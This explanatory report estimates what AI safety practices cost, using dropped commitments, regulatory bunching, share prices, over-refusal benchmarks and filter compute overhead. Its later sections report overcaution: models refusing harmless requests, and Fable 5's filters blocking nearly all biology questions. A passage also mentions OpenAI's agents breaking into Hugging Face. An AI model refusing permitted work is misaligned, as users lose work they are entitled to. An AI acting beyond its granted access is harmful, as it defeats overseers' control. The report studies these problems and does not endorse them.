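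Google's two decisions give bounds in opposite directions. It eventually wrote the report, so writing it cost no more than b + r. It launched about three weeks before the card was ready instead of waiting, so it presumably thought that waiting would cost more than the benefit of publishing on time plus the penalty for being late. That second bound assumes that waiting was the only way to be on time. Dropping a practice gives a lower bound only on the cheapest way of keeping it, so if a few more staff could have finished the card by March, the bound applies to their wages and not to the much larger cost of a delayed launch.

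Google may also have thought it was keeping its promises. It called the claim that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", and a spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling them. A promise to publish a report does not necessarily require publishing it on launch day. If Google read its promises that way, it would have expected almost no penalty until the criticism began.

Rivals' behaviour probably also kept the penalty low. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" (Fortune, 2025). A customer who disliked Google's lateness had few better-documented models to switch to.

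### A postponed research goal

Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish a list of safety goals and report its progress on them. According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, one goal was to begin "moonshot" research into protecting its models from the most capable attackers. On 5 May 2026, the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that it could use the resources to speed up another goal, a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety.

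Here the company named the opportunity cost, which outsiders usually have to guess. The best other use of the staff for those four and a half months was a different safety project. The decision shows that Anthropic valued faster progress on ordinary security more than an early start on the moonshots. It doesn't show that the research would have cost much profit, and it would be a mistake to count the postponement as a retreat from safety under commercial pressure. Competition still matters indirectly, because a company with more time or more security engineers could have done both.

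In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the first phase. It had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, but had put off the matching physical protections in favour of other work. Much of the effort went into running real workloads in the prototypes to find out how much the security would reduce productivity. Anthropic may therefore soon have a direct measurement of that reduction under its strictest security, but it has not published one.

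### Practices that survived

The new policy removed the pause pledge but kept Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which the company calls ASL-3. These protections include filters on requests and answers, tests by outside hackers, and security for the model's weights. In its post about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it could introduce them on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

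Anthropic's decision to keep the practices shows that they cost at most b + r, the amount it would lose by removing them. To put that limit in dollars, an outsider has to estimate the loss. If incidents, nervous corporate customers and bad press would together cost at most 5% of a year's revenue, the limit is about $3.4 billion a year at the revenue rate of the third quarter of 2026. The limit holds if the 5% is right, but the real cost could be a hundredth of it.

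One company kept ASL-3 and dropped the pause pledge on the same day. This implies that ASL-3 costs less than the pledge did only if b + r was no larger for ASL-3. But b + r was probably larger for ASL-3, because its filters protect models that customers are already using, while the pledge concerned a pause that might never happen.

OpenAI kept a stricter promise than the one Anthropic dropped. Its 2025 framework says that it will halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it paused work on its Astra model until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, so it could have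 called the evidence unclear and avoided the label. Accepting it suggests that the extra safeguards cost less than b + r. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so b and r were both unusually high and their sum is a loose upper bound. A company might keep an expensive rule in the month after an accident and drop it a year later.

Sometimes an outsider knows what a practice costs and can infer the minimum value the developer places on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute. By adopting it, OpenAI showed that the monitoring and the avoided penalty were together worth at least that much to it.

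### Other reasons for dropping a practice

A developer may drop a practice after learning that it does less good than hoped. Anthropic used to check a sample of its training data against the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and a later trial again found nothing. When the benefit is near zero, almost any cost would justify stopping, so the decision reveals hardly anything about c. The trial results make this explanation believable. It would be more believable still if the company didn't resume the check even when it became nearly free, for example because a model could do it.

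Part of Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause pledge is that the pledge's benefit fell. The company had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and federal politics moved towards growth and competitiveness. This made the pledge less worthwhile even if its cost stayed the same. An outsider could check whether cost also mattered by watching what Anthropic does if the benefit recovers. If Congress began to respond to such test results and the company still refused to restore the pledge, cost would be the better explanation.

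Developers also drop practices that they consider impossible. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest of its five levels of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If no amount of money would buy a practice in time, an outsider can't infer its cost from the decision to drop it. An outsider can ask independent engineers whether the standard is achievable, and check whether any rival has met it. Claims of impossibility deserve some suspicion, since developers often call a practice impossible when it would take too long or disrupt too much. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

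Replacement changes the inequality itself. If the new practice has cost c′, benefit b′ and penalty r′, the switch shows only that

c − c′ > (b − b′) + (r − r′)

If a developer replaces a $10 million team with an equally good arrangement that costs $9 million, and nobody complains, outsiders can infer from the decision that the old team cost more than the new arrangement, but not whether either was expensive.

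OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian article based on Financial Times reporting. The company still calls the Preparedness Framework the basis of its approach. Whether OpenAI replaced the team's work or cut it depends on how many hours and how much compute the other teams spend on the same tests. Outsiders might be able to infer this from OpenAI's published reports on new models, if the number of tests or the time allowed for them changes noticeably.

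A weaker penalty can also explain a dropped practice, and this case is the most useful for estimating cost. Suppose the benefit b stays at $10 million while the penalty r falls from $50 million to $20 million because the public has lost interest. If the developer kept the practice before the fall and dropped it afterward, and the cost c did not change, then c lies between $30 million and $60 million. This method requires an event that changed only the penalty. Changes in political climate rarely qualify, since they also affect the benefit of a safety promise. It would be better evidence if a company dropped a practice in one country after a legal change there but kept it elsewhere.

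### When developers do not choose by cost

The limited safety budget that Redwood Research describes could come from a careful developer that competition forces to hurry, or from a company that cares less about the risks but concedes a fixed amount to safety-minded staff and lets them choose how to spend it.

The inequality can fail even in this well-behaved case. Suppose staff spend their $10 million budget on a filter ($6 million) and tests ($4 million). They drop an audit that costs $3 million because it reduces risk less per dollar than the other two, although it would bring the company $3.5 million in benefits and avoided penalties (b + r). Anthropic's postponed research looks like a decision of this sort.

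Redwood also argues that a developer with a bigger lead will normally spend more on safety, because extra speed is worth less to it. A company may therefore drop a practice when a rival catches up because the opportunity cost has risen, even though the practice takes as many staff and chips as before. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread quickly between companies.

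The problem is worse when a developer chooses measures to satisfy other people. Redwood argues that the cost to the developer may then explain less than half of what is politically achievable. How easily people understand a demand and who happens to support it may matter more. The inequality can still hold for each practice, but r now varies so much that the practices the developer keeps may be the costly ones.

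| Hypothetical practice | Cost | Private benefit | Penalty for dropping it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public audit | $30 million | $5 million | $40 million | Keep |
| Internal review of logs | $2 million | $1 million | almost none | Drop |

An outsider who assumed equal penalties would conclude that reviewing logs costs more than the audit. OpenAI's promise of compute resembles the second row in that nobody outside could check it. Evidence from inside a company would help show how it decides which practices to keep. A company that keeps cheap, useful practices that no outsider can see is probably weighing safety against cost, while one that drops those and keeps conspicuous ones is probably responding to its audience.

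### Promises that nobody sees

Outsiders can only see a company drop a practice they knew it had. A developer that never promised to halt training cannot break that promise, however expensive a halt would be. METR's December 2025 comparison lists no conditions for halting development in the policies of xAI, Amazon, Cohere or Naver. These companies may have expected halting to cost too much, or they may never have considered it.

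Companies choose which promises to publish, and they presumably prefer ones that look affordable. The practices they keep will therefore include many cheap or vague ones, and the practices they drop will include many that turned out more expensive than expected. Averaging the costs of dropped practices would exaggerate the cost of a typical practice, and averaging the costs of kept ones would understate it.

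Outsiders can find some changes to published policies only by comparing the old and new texts line by line. A critic quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* complained that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models with some further training, and had left this off its list of changes. Under a footnote in the 2025 framework, such models will ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a big jump in ability.

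A developer that discloses its goals can look worse than one that doesn't, because a developer with undisclosed goals will appear never to miss one. Anthropic dates and explains each change to its roadmap, though it withholds some details for security reasons, so outsiders can count its postponements. Its policy also bars it from using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns, which makes a broken promise there more likely to become public.

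How companies word their promises will affect how much outsiders can learn in future. Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Missing such a goal probably brings a smaller penalty than breaking a firm pledge. That lowers b + r, so a missed goal will imply a lower minimum cost for the safety practice than a broken pledge would.

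## What firms' behaviour at thresholds, loopholes and on stock markets reveals

An outsider can infer a dollar cost from a dropped promise only if they can also estimate the benefit and the penalty. Economists studying older industries have found choices where one of the alternatives has a price they can observe or calculate, including a loophole in US fuel-economy rules and the firm sizes at which banking and securities rules start to apply. They also use share prices to estimate what investors think a rule will cost.

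### The flexible-fuel loophole

US law sets a minimum average mileage for the cars each manufacturer sells. Outsiders can't easily see what it costs to build more efficient cars, because the expense is mixed up with their other design costs. But *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011) describes a second way to comply, with a cost that outsiders could observe. Carmakers could make some cars flexible-fuel, able to run on either petrol or a blend containing ethanol, and regulators credited these cars with far better mileage than they achieved.

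A carmaker that wants to maximise profit uses whichever method is cheaper for the next small gain in its official average fuel economy. Suppose it sells a million cars a year and can raise that average by one mile per gallon by making 120,000 of them flexible-fuel, at $150 each. That costs $18 million, or $18 for every car it sells. If real improvements achieved the same gain for less, the company would make more of them and convert fewer cars, and if they cost more, it would do the reverse. A company that does some of each must therefore be paying about $18 per car at the margin for each mile per gallon of real improvement.

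With actual data, Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost carmakers just $9–27 per vehicle.

The price of the parts must be the whole cost of using the loophole, which would not be true if buyers disliked flexible-fuel cars or paid extra for them. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, reports that these cars sold for the same price as others and that 75% of consumers in one survey did not know their cars had the feature. The carmaker must also be free to use the loophole more. The law capped the gain at 1.2 miles per gallon. For a company that had reached the cap, the price of the loophole gives only a lower bound on what it was paying for real improvements, which may have been much more.

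No AI law seems to contain a loophole of this kind. The method works only if companies can meet a standard by degrees and buy a substitute at a known price, whereas SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A future law might create the right conditions if it required developers to review a certain share of their AI agents' actions and let them use either their own staff or a licensed outside firm that charged $2 per review. A developer that used both would appear to pay about $2 for its own reviews at the margin. But if it disliked showing its logs to outsiders, it might pay its own staff $3 per review, and the $2 estimate would be too low.

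### Banks that stop at $10 billion

Many rules apply only to firms above a certain size, so a firm slightly over the threshold can escape them by shrinking. Economists call the resulting cluster of firms just below the threshold "bunching". A firm that gives up more to stay below the threshold must expect the rules to cost it more.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, applied this idea to the Dodd–Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. The act required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on debit-card fees, report to a new consumer agency and set up a risk committee. Further rules began at $50 billion. Before the act, there were 1.09 banks with assets of $10–11 billion for every bank with $9–10 billion. Afterwards, the ratio fell to 0.42.

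A simplified example shows how to estimate the cost of rules from a cluster of banks just below the threshold. Suppose that without the rules, ten banks would have had $10–11 billion in assets and another ten $11–12 billion. Once the rules begin, there are ten extra banks just under $10 billion, none at $10–11 billion, and still ten at $11–12 billion. Shrinking and complying are therefore equally expensive for a bank that would otherwise have had $11 billion, so the cost of the rules equals the profit that this marginal bank loses by shrinking to $10 billion.

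To calculate the lost profit, Alvero and colleagues use a model in which a bank must offer higher interest rates to attract more deposits. A bank that would have had assets of s and shrinks to the threshold T keeps this share of its profit (ln is the natural logarithm):

(1 + ln(s/T)) × T/s

When the bank shrinks from $11 billion to $10 billion, it keeps 90.9% of its assets, but it can pay depositors less, so it earns 9.5% more on each remaining dollar. Together, these changes reduce its profit by only 0.43%. Banks in the study earned about 1.6% of their assets a year, or $176 million for a bank with $11 billion, so the rules cost this bank about $750,000 a year.

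| Size the marginal bank would have had | Cost of the rules, as a share of profit |
|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | 0.12% |
| $11 billion | 0.43% |
| $12 billion | 1.5% |
| $17 billion | 10% |

The estimates were 0.41% of profit for the rules that begin at $10 billion and a further 0.11% for those that begin at $50 billion. Together they come to about $4.2 million a year for a bank with $50 billion in assets. Surveys had produced much higher figures, 1.8% of profit in one and 9.9% in another. If the rules at $10 billion cost 9.9% of profit, even banks that would otherwise have had almost $17 billion in assets would be expected to shrink to $10 billion to avoid them. In the data, the largest bank that shrank to avoid the rules would otherwise have had only about $11 billion.

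Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate their costs in surveys to win looser rules. Part of the gap between survey and bunching estimates may instead arise because bunching can't measure the cost of rules that apply to banks of every size, while bankers might include that cost in their survey answers.

The researchers also looked for the cost in the banks' accounts. They compared legal, computing, audit and similar expenses at banks above and below $10 billion, before and after the act, and found no significant increase. They did not conclude that the rules cost nothing. A requirement to hold more capital, for example, costs a bank money without appearing as an expense, and some banks had shrunk to avoid the rules.

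One of the bunching estimate's two main assumptions is that bank sizes would have been spread smoothly around $10 billion without the rules. This is well supported, because banks did not cluster there before 2010 or at other round numbers, such as $20 billion, afterwards. The estimate also fell by about half after Congress loosened the rules in 2018, although only one year of data was available after the change.

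The other assumption, about how much profit a bank loses by shrinking, is harder to check. If profit per dollar had stayed the same, the bank in the example would have lost 9.1% of its profit, and the same cluster would imply a cost about 21 times as high. That extreme is unlikely, because a bank that earned as much on its last dollar as on its first would normally have wanted to be bigger already. But the true loss could be between the one assumed earlier and 9.1%.

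### What it costs to be a public company

Companies listed on US stock markets also bunch below regulatory thresholds. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) examines rules that depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Companies once had to disclose more when their float reached $25 million. At $75 million, they had to pay an outside auditor to check their internal controls, and at $700 million, newly listed companies lost several exemptions. The paper uses annual reports from 1994 to 2018 and finds that companies clustered below all three thresholds in the years when the rules applied, but not in other years.

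Companies mostly stayed below the thresholds by paying cash out to shareholders and borrowing more, while their investment and operations hardly changed. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the float is measured, but not in the next one. The marginal company's loss therefore comes from too much debt. The researchers took the size of that loss from earlier work on corporate borrowing, and their main results held when they used another estimate.

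The researchers estimated that the rules cost the median company 4.1% of its market value. They had direct evidence only from companies near the three thresholds, so they extended it to the rest by estimating how much of the cost is fixed and how much grows with size. Columbia Business School reports later figures from the research: 1.2–1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds and 4.3% for the median company. The figures for companies near the thresholds are more reliable because they need less extrapolation.

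These costs discouraged some companies from going public. Ewens and colleagues estimate that removing all these costs would raise a venture-backed start-up's chance of going public in a given year from 0.95% to 1.4%. That increase would reverse only 7.4% of the decline in this chance since 2000.

### Compute and revenue thresholds in AI law

AI laws have thresholds too. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

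No developer is publicly known to have kept a model or its revenue below one of these thresholds to avoid the rules. A model that falls below a threshold is, by itself, weak evidence of avoidance. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, before the EU duties began, and US export controls limited its supply of chips, so it had good reason to use compute sparingly whatever the EU required.

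The largest developers could not realistically stay below the revenue threshold. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $500 million about every three days. A smaller developer might have a choice. Suppose it earns a 20% profit on its sales and compliance would cost it $3.2 million a year, as for the unprepared rival in the earlier SB 53 example. If its profit responded to size as a bank's does in the model, it would hold its revenue at $500 million unless it could exceed about $640 million. But a company whose sales triple every year would pass through that range in under three months. By holding back, it would also give up the following year's growth, which is probably worth far more than $3.2 million. Many young developers make no profit at all, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

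There are also too few developers for a statistical estimate. The banking study used about 40,000 quarterly observations, while METR's comparison of safety policies covered twelve companies. Suppose three developers have revenue of $400–600 million and each is equally likely to be above or below the $500 million threshold. All three would be below it by chance one time in eight, so an outsider couldn't be confident that they were avoiding the rules, even if all three were. An outsider would need five developers, all below the threshold, to bring that chance under the usual limit of 5%.

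Counting models instead of companies gives more observations, since outside estimates put dozens of models above 10²⁵ operations. But many come from the same few developers, so they aren't independent. Most developers don't publish their training compute, and an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful when a handful of companies choose their training budgets to fit the chips they have.

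Even with better data, bunching at a threshold would show only what a law adds to a developer's costs, which can be far less than the cost of the practice itself. The estimate would also combine the costs of every duty that begins at that threshold, without separating incident reporting from security or testing.

A developer that crosses a threshold reveals an upper bound on what it expects compliance to cost. Suppose a developer with a model above the EU threshold earns $2 billion a year in profit from European customers. It could avoid the EU rules by leaving that market, so if it stays, it presumably expects compliance to cost less than $2 billion a year. That bound is too loose to settle most arguments about safety costs, but it would rule out claims of a higher cost.

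A cluster might be easier to find at a lower threshold. The European Commission uses 10²³ operations as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose, and many more developers train models of about that size. But the duties there mostly concern documentation and copyright, so the estimate would not measure the cost of testing for dangerous abilities.

### Share prices and news of a rule

When investors learn that a company faces a new cost, its share price should fall by roughly the value of the profits they expect it to lose. An event study measures that fall. The analyst first uses past prices to work out how the share normally moves with the market, and then calculates the abnormal return, the part of the day's movement that this relationship does not explain:

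Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share responds to the market (a different b from the private benefit in the keep-or-drop inequality). Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5. On the day a legislature passes a safety law, the market falls by 1% and the developer's shares fall by 3%. The analyst would have expected a fall of 1.5%, so the abnormal return is −1.5%. For a company worth $200 billion, that is a loss of $3 billion. Because a share price reflects expected profits in all future years, the law might cost $3 billion once, or about $300 million a year for ever if investors discount future profits at 10%.

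G. William Schwert of the University of Rochester described in 1981 how economists could use such studies to measure the effects of regulation, according to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*. He cautioned that share prices respond only to news that investors did not expect, and that analysts often struggle to find the date when expectations changed. In the example, if investors already thought the law had a 60% chance of passing, they would have marked the shares down by 60% of its cost. The $3 billion fall would then be the remaining 40%, and the full cost would be $7.5 billion.

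Binder's *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (1985) examined twenty major changes in US regulation since 1887. It found that share prices had "surprisingly little ability" to detect their effects, because investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements. The lack of a share-price reaction therefore doesn't show that a rule costs nothing.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have both been listed for many years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even a large change in the cost of AI safety would hardly move their shares. Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November 2026, are much more useful because the company sells little except AI. There appears to be no published event study of how a developer's safety announcements affected its share price.

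Anthropic's announcement of 30 November shows how difficult one would be. If trading began on 19 November as planned, the shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, and analysts usually want months of prices to estimate a and b. If the six-week delay was the one in the October prospectus, investors also knew about it before the shares had a market price. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind reported a leap in its Gemini model, which alone could have lowered Anthropic's share price. Anthropic also announced several measures at once, so analysts couldn't work out the cost of each from a single price movement.

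If a developer announces that it is delaying a model to improve its security, investors may also conclude that its security was worse than they had thought, or that the next model is unusually valuable. The shares could then fall by more than the delay costs, or even rise.

Ordinary share price movements would hide most safety costs anyway. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its abnormal return typically varies by 3% a day. An analyst could be fairly confident only about a movement of around 6%, or $60 billion. The high estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay was $4.8 billion, less than a tenth of that. Averaging over many announcements reduces the noise, but detecting an effect that small would take about 150 announcements with effects of similar size.

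An event study is more likely to work when a law threatens a large part of a developer's profits and its outcome is uncertain. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, after weeks of public doubt about whether he would sign it. The timing suited an event study, but Anthropic was not yet listed. A similar surprise now would at least let an analyst look for a large cost, and the lack of a clear share-price reaction could rule out the most extreme claims, if nothing else important happened that day.

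## What public tests of refusals, speed and capability show

Anyone with an account can also test a developer's model directly by sending it prompts and recording whether it answers, how fast and how well. To estimate lost sales from the results, an analyst has to make assumptions about customers.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it by sending a model many such prompts and calculating the share it declines.

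Two sets of test prompts established the method for measuring over-refusal. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 harmless prompts, generated by having language models rewrite harmful requests. A test needs harmful prompts too, because a model that answered everything would have a perfect over-refusal score.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found over-refusal rates on OR-Bench from 0.26% to 40.70%. One model, Llama-3-8B, declined to build a website with "debatable content". The models that refused more harmless requests were no better at refusing harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03, practically zero). So a high over-refusal rate may only mean that a developer has tuned its safeguards badly. The rate shows what customers lose today, but the developer might be able to provide the same protection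 while refusing far fewer harmless requests.

The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step scale, from a direct answer at step 1 to a reply at step 5 that rejects even safe related requests or ends the conversation. Step 2 covers hedged and partial answers. Suppose a model gives 960 replies at step 1, 30 at step 2 and 10 at steps 3 to 5. Its refusal rate is 1% if only steps 3 to 5 count as refusals and 4% if step 2 also counts.

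*AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept spoken requests and found over-refusal rates of 48.80% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.40% for MiMo-V2-Omni. Changing the system prompt, which gives a model its standing instructions, could also change the same model's rate noticeably.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lets outsiders estimate the drawbacks of one system prompt. Anthropic tested the model in seven languages, first without a system prompt and then with a near-final version of the one it uses on Claude.ai.

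| Claude Fable 5.1 | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |

The system prompt raises over-refusal by about a third of a percentage point and improves the handling of harmful requests by almost five points. The model is the same in both columns, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prompt fairly well, although a system prompt also contains instructions unrelated to safety.

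### What Anthropic's misuse filters cost

Anthropic's researchers have published detailed cost figures for two generations of misuse filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two small classifier models. One reads each request, and the other reads the answer as it appears and can cut it off. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and a later version refused 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

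That increase amounts to only 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The increase also includes any justified refusals.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the same filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, based on Anthropic's prices rather than measurements of its machines. They found that the average request contained 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the main model, and $0.80 per million input tokens for the small model behind the classifiers. At those prices, an average request cost 6.7 cents to answer and 1.6 cents to check, so checking added about 24%.

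Nearly all of the 1.6 cents pays for reading the long request. For a 100-token request with a 600-token answer, the same method gives an overhead of 6%, so a developer whose customers ask short questions would pay proportionally much less for this filter. If Anthropic earned a higher profit margin on the small model than on the large one, the true overhead was below 23.7%.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported on the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They compared four designs, with the older one set at 100 as the baseline.

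| Design | Relative compute | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the small classifier accounts for 77% of the system's cost because it reads every exchange, though it passes only about 10% of them to the larger classifier. The fourth design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The researchers ran this design on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It was the hardest of the four to get around in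 their security tests, so the savings did not come from weaker protection.

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute, but that compares the fourth design with the compute-heavy second one. Compared with the first, the reduction is about 29-fold. The first design differs slightly from the January 2025 system because it uses a smaller classifier for answers. If it still added about 23.7% to compute, the fourth adds roughly 0.8%, a figure Cunningham and colleagues do not give.

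The cost of filtering therefore seems to have fallen from almost a quarter of running costs to about 1% in one year. Using the 2025 figure for the 2026 system would overstate the cost almost thirtyfold. But developers may use filters more widely as filters get cheaper and models more dangerous, which can raise the total cost again.

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flags a request, a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. That is a much larger share than the 0.05% of requests refused by an earlier filter, even allowing for the many requests in a session.

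At first, Fable 5's filters blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. By the reasoning used for dropped commitments, Anthropic must have expected the broad filters to cost it less than that delay. On 7 August, two months after the launch, a retrained filter cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A cost estimate made in July would have been far too high for biology users by September.

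### Test prompts and real traffic

Benchmarks such as OR-Bench usually give much higher refusal rates than ordinary traffic because their designers look for prompts that confuse models. If a model refuses 20% of such prompts, and 1% of customers' requests resemble them, those refusals amount to 0.2% of all requests.

How often Fable 5 refuses or falls back depends heavily on the questions it is given. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded them on about 8% of its tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from another tester, Vals AI. Anthropic's figure best reflects the average customer's experience, but a biologist's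 experience in June was probably closer to Vals AI's results.

Benchmarks can also understate refusals. Anthropic ran the Fable 5.1 tests in the earlier table without its production filters, so the results exclude any refusals those filters cause. A developer may also tune a filter to a benchmark. Sharma and colleagues chose their settings so that refusals on OR-Bench would rise by no more than five percentage points, which makes OR-Bench a poor independent test of that filter.

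Most benchmarks send one prompt at a time, while a real job may involve hundreds. If a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests at random, a conversation with 20 requests has a 1% chance of at least one refusal. For an AI agent that makes 1,000 requests during a job, the chance is 39%. Real refusals cluster in certain subjects, so they will affect fewer jobs than this suggests but interrupt those jobs repeatedly. No test counts the customers who have stopped making requests because they expect a refusal.

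### Why speed reveals little

A filter that must approve a request before the model starts will lengthen the time to first token, the wait before the answer begins. A filter that reads the answer as it appears may reduce the output speed, measured in tokens per second. Artificial Analysis publishes both measures, along with the time a model takes to complete a task. It normally repeats its tests every six hours, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*.

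Many things besides safety practices affect speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists 57 tokens per second for Anthropic's model and 73 for OpenAI's. The difference could come from the size of the models, the chips they run on or the number of customers who share each server. Servers handle many requests at once, so answers slow down at busy times. A developer may also route one request to an idle data centre and the next to a crowded one.

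A fast model may still have expensive safeguards. If a filter slowed the model, Anthropic could make up for it with more or better chips, and customers would notice nothing. A filter can also run on separate machines at the same time as the model, which adds compute but no delay. Speed also varies within a single model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* gives 52 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5 at a higher effort setting, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed.

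Repeated tests would detect only large effects. Suppose a new filter slows a model by 2%, while the model's speed varies by about 10% from test to test for other reasons. An outsider would need about 400 tests before the filter is added and 400 after to detect the slowdown reliably. At four tests a day, this would take 200 days, during which the developer would probably change its hardware or the model.

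Outsiders can avoid these problems by downloading an open-weight model and timing it with and without a filter on the same computer. The result will be accurate for that filter and computer, but a frontier developer may use a more efficient design.

### Capability before and after safety training

Open-weight models also let researchers measure what safety training does to a model's abilities. They test a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, and test it again. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as

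Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is the score on reasoning tests, θ₀ stands for the model's weights before safety training, and θ for its weights afterwards. If Δ is negative, its size is the safety tax. A model whose score falls from 70% to 63% has paid a tax of seven points, and one whose score stays the same or rises has paid none.

Early studies looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study, which found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Merging models, for example by averaging the weights from before and after RLHF, was the most successful remedy they tried.

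In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason at length before they answer. Training in reasoning made a model more capable but less safe, and safety training then restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability. They tried two sets of safety examples, and according to the survey, the set that made the model safer also did more damage to its other abilities. This suggests that each further gain in safety reduces those abilities further, although two sets of examples are too few to show how quickly.

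As with other safety practices, the estimated effect depends on the baseline, here the model used to measure the capability lost to safety training. Suppose a model scores 50% at first, 70% after reasoning training and then 63% after safety training. Its final score is seven points below the reasoning model's but 13 points above the original's. The seven-point loss is the relevant figure for a developer that would otherwise have sold the reasoning model without safety training.

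Even those seven points may not all be due to the safety examples. Any extra training can disturb what a model has learned, so a researcher should give a second copy the same amount of training on ordinary examples. If that copy fell to 67%, only four of the seven points would be due to the safety examples.

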